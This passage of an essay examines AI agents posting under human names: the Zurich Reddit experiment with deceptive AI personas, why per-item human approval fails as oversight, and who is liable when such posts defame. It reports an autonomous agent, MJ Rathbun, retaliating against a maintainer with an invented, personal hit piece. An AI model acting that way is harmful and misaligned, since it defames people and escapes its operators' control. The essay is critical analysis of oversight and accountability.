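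The draft paper reported that AI comments tailored to the poster earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, untailored ones 17 per cent and those from the specially trained model 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human comments. The one-point difference between tailored and untailored comments could easily be chance, so the profiling added little or nothing.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. The human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote only two lines, while the AI comments had a median length of 226 words and were each chosen from 16 candidates. The researchers also excluded posts that people later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. Even if none of the excluded posts had produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would have been about 6.6 per cent, assuming three groups of equal size, so the deletions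 probably don't explain all of its advantage. A delta shows that someone reported a change of mind that day, but nobody checked whether the change lasted.

The draft adds that members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, but this is weak evidence that nobody suspected it. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that the forum's Rule 3 did not prevent members from discussing the fake accounts under that announcement, which suggests the rule normally discourages such accusations.

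The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The reaction was furious. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts by itself, though the order of events is unclear.

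404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. It also quotes the instructions for the AI that profiled users, which included the false statement that these users "have provided informed consent". The moderators complained that the team had switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

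The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that the project yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit said it would do more to verify that users are human.

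### Why the review did not stop the false identities

The Zurich reviewers had good conditions for checking each comment. If the median length is typical, the comments total about 346,000 words, which would take 24 hours to read at Brysbaert's rate, or about 12 minutes a day over four months. The reviewers could see the posts, understood the system, and could have refused any comment. Their one reason not to refuse a comment was that the study might lose an observation.

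The reviewers must also have noticed the false identities. One comment began "I'm a male survivor", and they knew an AI had written it.

The researchers let deceptive comments through because they were checking for harm. They wrote that they "manually reviewed each comment posted to ensure they were not harmful". Deceiving members was part of the plan, so they had no reason to reject a comment for being deceptive. According to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), they later argued that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, and that members had to be unaware of the AI for the test to be realistic. The review may have stopped other things, such as dangerous medical advice, but the draft doesn't report how many comments the researchers rejected.

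A false claim has to clear two hurdles to get published:

P(stopped) = P(reviewer notices) × P(reviewer rejects it, having noticed)

For the invented identities, the probability of noticing the problem was presumably close to 1 and the probability of rejecting it once noticed close to 0, so checking stopped almost none of them. A tired programmer is unlikely to notice the dangerous command but would refuse it if she did. Someone who notices half the false claims and rejects 60 per cent of those stops 30 per cent of the false claims, the same share as someone who notices 30 per cent and rejects them all.

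Requiring a person to approve each item is a check on the agent only if that person wants readers to get the truth. The consultant who files comments in strangers' names might carefully proofread each one before filing it. People who post under their own names face a milder temptation to deceive. Rui Costa might notice that his agent has invented a grateful client and leave the sentence in because it could attract real clients.

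### Better ways to ask for approval

Several changes to the approval process could make people notice more, and one or two might make them more willing to reject.

| Change | What it can improve | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on drafts per day | Fatigue and lack of time | Claims the person can't judge |
| A required edit | Approving with a single tap | Token edits, such as one comma |
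| Planted errors | Inattention, and not knowing one's own catch rate | Mistakes unlike the planted ones |
| A summary of the whole batch | The choice of conversations to join | False details inside a draft |
| Asking for the person's view first | Opinions that come from the agent | Details the AI adds afterwards |

A cap on daily drafts reduces the number of false claims published even if it doesn't make anyone more careful. With ten drafts a day instead of forty, the 2 per cent error rate produces 1.4 false claims a week, and a reviewer who catches 30 per cent of them publishes about one instead of 3.9. She needs only 11 minutes to read all ten drafts properly. The decline in Anthropic's test from 17 to 5 per cent suggests that shorter queues might also raise the catch rate, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. A cap also does not prevent deliberate lies,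 and the Zurich team averaged only about 13 comments a day.

Requiring users to edit a draft doesn't ensure that they check its claims. If the app won't post a draft until Helen has changed something, she can replace "dropped" with "fell" and leave the figure of six weeks unchanged. Improving the text takes work, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than they would have spent writing their own. A better rule would make correcting a claim as easy as approving it, for example with a button beside "six weeks" that deletes the figure.

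Planted errors turn Anthropic's test into a routine. The app would occasionally slip in a draft with a known false claim, block it from publication whatever Helen did, and tell her if she had approved it. This also gives an estimate of the real errors she has missed. If she catches a share c of the planted claims and k real ones, she has probably missed about

k × (1 − c) / c

real ones, provided the two kinds are equally hard to spot. If she catches 30 per cent of the plants and two real false claims in a week, about 4.7 others have gone out under her name. With two plants a day it would take a month or so to get a usable estimate. Plenty of users would presumably find the tests insulting and switch to an agent that doesn't do them.

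Anthropic's data provides some support for batch summaries. Users rejected only 3 per cent of individual requests, but 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. Users are more likely to disagree with a plan, so attention doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a list of forty conversations with a line on each would let Helen say "nothing about pay, and leave Tom to me", which she could hardly decide by looking at one card at a time. She would then need to see the drafts, because a summary such as "shares experience of the 2023 trial" doesn't show the invented figure.

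The approval screen could also show where each claim came from. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce over-reliance when they make its answer easy to check. A paragraph on why the agent is confident in its reply would probably make Helen less careful. If the screen instead showed the sentence "errors went up at first" from her old email, next to a note that the agent found no source for "six weeks", she could read both in seconds and see the problem. Software could do this only for claims that leave a record, not for the picker's daughter and her swimming lessons, since only Helen knows whether that conversation took place.

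Asking for Helen's view before drafting changes the most. *Trusting the Tool* also summarises evidence that people rely on AI less when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. The agent could show her Tom's post and ask what she thinks. If she types "errors rose, then fell, but overtime ate the savings", she supplies the opinion and the detail the agent would have left out, and the draft she approves is much closer to one she has edited. If she spends 30 seconds on each note and 65 seconds reading, ten replies a day take about 16 minutes.

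She will sometimes have nothing to type, in which case the agent should probably not reply. A company that markets its agent by how much it gets done may not like this. A person who wants to deceive can also answer the question as easily as anyone else. The Zurich researchers, for example, could have typed "disagree with him, as a trauma counsellor", read the draft carefully and approved it.

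## Who answers for what an agent posts

Some false comments will get past approval because a tired person misses them or a dishonest one lets them through. People usually assume that whoever approved a comment is accountable for it. "Accountable" can mean that readers can find out who the approver is, that the approver can explain and correct the comment, or that the approver suffers the consequences if it does harm.

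Helen is accountable for her approved reply to Tom in the first and last of these senses. Her name and photograph are on it, and if the claim about six weeks turns out to be false, Tom will think less of her, not of her software. But when he asks what she did about the six bad weeks, she can't tell him, because she doesn't know where the figure came from. If she asks her agent, it may well produce a convincing explanation, but it will be writing it on the spot, and the real cause may have been different. The best she can do is check the old email and withdraw the claim.

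Some communities require people to be able to explain what they submit. The volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, accept new code only if a human can show that they understand the change. This works for code because a maintainer can question the contributor before accepting the change. On a social network, readers can ask questions only after a comment has appeared.

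### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 one of those volunteers, Scott Shambaugh, turned down code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Matplotlib's policy ruled the code out, and that the maintainers had also set the task aside to help new programmers learn.

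The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". It had searched the web for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) noted at the time that it also linked to the post from the discussion of the code. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

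At first nobody knew who ran the agent. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

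A personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", along with instructions to champion free speech and not be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, so the operator didn't know when some of these lines had appeared. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After people complained, the operator told the agent only to "act more professional". The agent ran for another six days, and the operator didn't explain why in the statement. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and its GitHub account then went quiet.

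If the operator's statement is true, the agent had standing permission to act and almost no supervision. Shambaugh's careful but personal estimate is a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human pretended to be an agent. The attack came eight hours into 59 hours of activity that continued day and night. The operator's statement used curly apostrophes where the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggests that different writers produced them. But Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub, so he couldn't rule out a private instruction.

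The operator was not accountable in any of the three senses. Nobody could identify them, they wrote that they did not know why the agent had attacked Shambaugh, and no legal consequences seem to have followed. X requires an automated account to link to a human-managed one, and the European Commission's view is that an agent should name its principal, but either measure would have helped only if the operator had complied. Other cases may have gone unrecorded. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents (Matias, 2026).

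### Two cases where named people took the blame

The news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. His blog blocks AI tools, and he guesses that a chatbot made up the quotations because it couldn't read the blog. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh thinks accountability worked here because readers knew whom to blame and the site had a reputation to protect.

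People who submit AI output without checking it can face court penalties as well as embarrassment. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed the filing without checking the cases, even though signing a court filing carries a duty to check it.

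Both cases involved professionals, and someone had the power and the motive to investigate their mistakes. Nobody is likely to investigate Helen's claim about picking errors unless it costs someone money.

### Does an unread approval bind anyone?

The law of agency determines when one person's act binds another. If an agent acts without authority, the principal can ratify the act by approving it afterwards, and it then counts as if she had authorised it. The Ninth Circuit's federal jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification* (2025), requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". California's jury instruction, *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (Justia), quotes a case that requires knowledge of the material facts even when a court infers approval from conduct.

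Suppose Rui Costa, the energy consultant, has an agent that offers a stranger a free audit without Rui's permission. If Rui reads the offer and replies "Looking forward to it", he ratifies it. If he taps "Approve" on a weekly summary that says only "37 replies posted", he doesn't know about the offer, so on these tests he hasn't ratified it.

Rui might still be bound by the replies if he deliberately chose not to read them. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, protects people who didn't realise they lacked important facts. Rui knows he hasn't read the 37 replies, so a court could decide he accepted the risk. He would have a much better defence if the summary of the replies had misled him about their contents.

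Helen's case is different because she approved the reply before it appeared. Her tap was authorisation rather than ratification, which concerns "a prior act", in the Restatement's words as quoted by the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*. A principal can also authorise a whole type of act in advance, so a standing permission may bind Helen to comments she has never seen.

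It is also doubtful whether agency law applies to software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for another. Some legal scholars want to extend agency law to AI, as the title of *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) suggests. But a court could treat Helen's agent as a tool, like an email program, and hold that she posted the comment herself. Whether she had read it might then affect only how much she was at fault.

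Even if no court applies ratification to AI comments, the doctrine is a sensible standard for designing approval screens, because it bases the weight of an approval on what the person knew. The Restatement also requires human agents to disclose the material facts when they seek consent to a conflict of interest. A similar rule for apps would require them to flag any claim without a source.

### Who could be sued for defamation?

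Defamation law covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. Suppose Helen's agent had added a made-up accusation to its reply: "You covered up two injuries in your last trial." Tom might consider suing Helen, the network, or the company that makes the agent.

**Helen.** In the United States, a private individual suing for defamation generally has to show that the speaker was at least negligent, and approving an accusation unread looks negligent. A public figure must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court has held that failing to investigate isn't reckless by itself and that the speaker must have had serious doubts. A person who never read the accusation could therefore be safer from a politician's lawsuit than one who read it and had doubts. The politician could reply that publishing unread text from software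 known to invent things is reckless, which is a good argument but not yet an established rule.

Helen would have less protection at home in England, where a claimant must show serious harm but doesn't normally have to prove fault. Courts are starting to consider the liability of people who post AI text. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports a ruling against users, and *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) covers a University of Tennessee coach's case over AI-generated content.

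**The maker of the agent.** In the main American decision, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. ChatGPT had made a false statement about Mark Walters to one person, who had seen several warnings about errors and concluded that the statement was false (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was so weak that it offers limited guidance. He adds that if disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. In our example, however, the disclaimer would be in Helen's app, where Tom would never see it.

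On 24 July, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a stronger claim, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Robert Starbuck, an activist, alleges that Google's AI made 22 false statements about him, including invented criminal convictions, after he had complained to the company's legal department. At this stage the court had to assume that the allegations were true and ask only whether the claim could succeed, so the ruling doesn't mean Google is liable. Starbuck, whom both sides treat as a public figure, must still prove that the people at Google responsible for the statements knew they were false or were reckless. His complaints could help him prove this. Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* argues that a company could be liable if it learns that its software keeps repeating a specific falsehood and doesn't act promptly.

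A Munich court went further on 9 June 2026, holding Google directly liable for AI summaries that linked two publishers to scams. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that the court called the summaries "the defendant's own statements" and rejected the argument that users could check the sources. According to Security Management, the ruling isn't final because Google said it would appeal.

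These cases concern text that a company's AI showed directly to its users. With Helen's reply, the maker could argue that it supplied a drafting aid and she chose to publish the result. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* recounts that OpenAI has described ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool" whose users are responsible for its output. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* compares this defence to treating the AI as word-processing software. The defence fits an edited draft well but is far less convincing when the user has given an agent standing permission to post, because the agent, unlike a word processor, can choose a stranger and publish an accusation against him.

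In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, so Tom probably couldn't sue the platform over Helen's comment. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* points out that a victim of online libel can usually sue the person who wrote it, whereas a chatbot's false answer has no human author. Tom has a person to sue because Helen approved the comment.

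Section 230 also protects users, so Helen might argue that the AI company supplied the words and she only passed them on. But the statute doesn't protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating the content, so her argument would fail if she gave the agent the idea. Her argument would be somewhat stronger if the agent chose the topic and wrote the whole comment, though a court might still hold her responsible for setting up the agent. Meta would have a harder time relying on Section 230 if its own agent, Muse, wrote a defamatory comment on Facebook, because Meta would have supplied both the platform and the words.

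### Should the account holder bear all of it?

There is a good argument for holding Helen fully responsible. She chose the agent and benefits from the visibility it brings. She can require it to ask before posting, and she can switch it off. She is also the only person Tom can easily find. If she could escape blame by saying her agent wrote the comment, anyone could say the same about a comment they typed themselves, and readers couldn't tell whether it was true. Full responsibility also gives her a reason to read the agent's drafts.

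*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over a technology can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators relied on misleading readings from another tank. Plant managers had also ignored repeated problems with clogged filters. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them obscured the part played by designers, managers and regulators.

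An approval screen can put its user in a similar position. If the app shows Helen two lines of a draft and hides the source, its designers have made the mistake more likely, yet only her name appears on the comment. Holding her responsible also gives the app's maker little reason to improve it, though the maker could prevent far more errors than she could by reading more carefully. In the earlier example of 292 drafts with false claims a year, halving the error rate would prevent 146 of them for Helen and 14.6 million across 100,000 similar users.

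But Helen had more choice than the plant's operators, who had little say in which reactor they ran. A person who gives up control for her own convenience also has little excuse for lacking it. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent not to ask and then escaped nearly all the blame, which is the opposite of a moral crumple zone. Elish's objection applies much better to an employee whose company installs a reply tool, sets a quota and expects her to press "Send" every few seconds. She has little control over the process and may gain nothing from it.

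### Sharing responsibility

A fairer arrangement would assign responsibility according to what each party can change.

| Party | What it controls | What it could answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Using the agent, its permissions and each approval | Correcting the comment and compensating anyone it harms |
| Employer or campaign | The choice of tool, quotas and deadlines | Making careful review impossible |
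| Maker of the agent | Default settings, the approval screen and error rates | Design faults, and known errors it doesn't fix |
| Platform | Visibility and removal | Ignoring well-founded complaints |

Shared responsibility can leave an injured person worse off if each party blames the others. Tom shouldn't have to work out whether the prompt, the model or the approval screen caused the false accusation. It would be better for the account holder to answer to him first and then recover a share from the maker or employer. If an employee posts on her employer's orders, the employer should answer first. Makers could still use their terms of service to push the cost back onto users, so legislators would probably have to limit such terms.

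### Records of who did what

Dividing responsibility this way requires evidence. An approval record could contain the agent's draft, any changes to it, the sources the agent used, the permission in force, and who approved the text and when. Shambaugh had to compare apostrophes to judge whether MJ Rathbun's operator had sent an instruction in the eight hours before the attack. An approval record might have shown this, but the operator ran the software and could have altered or deleted the record.

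Detailed records would also intrude on people's privacy. Helen's records could reveal her private emails, the posts her agent examined, and the political replies she decided not to publish. An employer or an opponent in court might demand the records. A record containing a real name could expose a whistleblower who posts under a pseudonym. Even Shambaugh, who had good reason to want the operator identified, withheld clues about the person's location and background because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

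Several design choices would reduce these drawbacks. The app could keep records on Helen's device, discard those for drafts she rejects, and delete the rest after a year, which is England's usual time limit for defamation claims. Some American states allow longer. When she posts, the app could send the platform a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the record and a random number. The code would reveal nothing about the record, but if she later disclosed the record and the number, anyone could check that the record hadn't changed since she posted. That check couldn't prove the record was accurate in the first place.

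Helen couldn't explain the "six weeks" in the reply to Tom, but the record would show that it first appeared in the agent's draft. If the record also showed that she approved the draft within seconds, she might prefer not to disclose the record.
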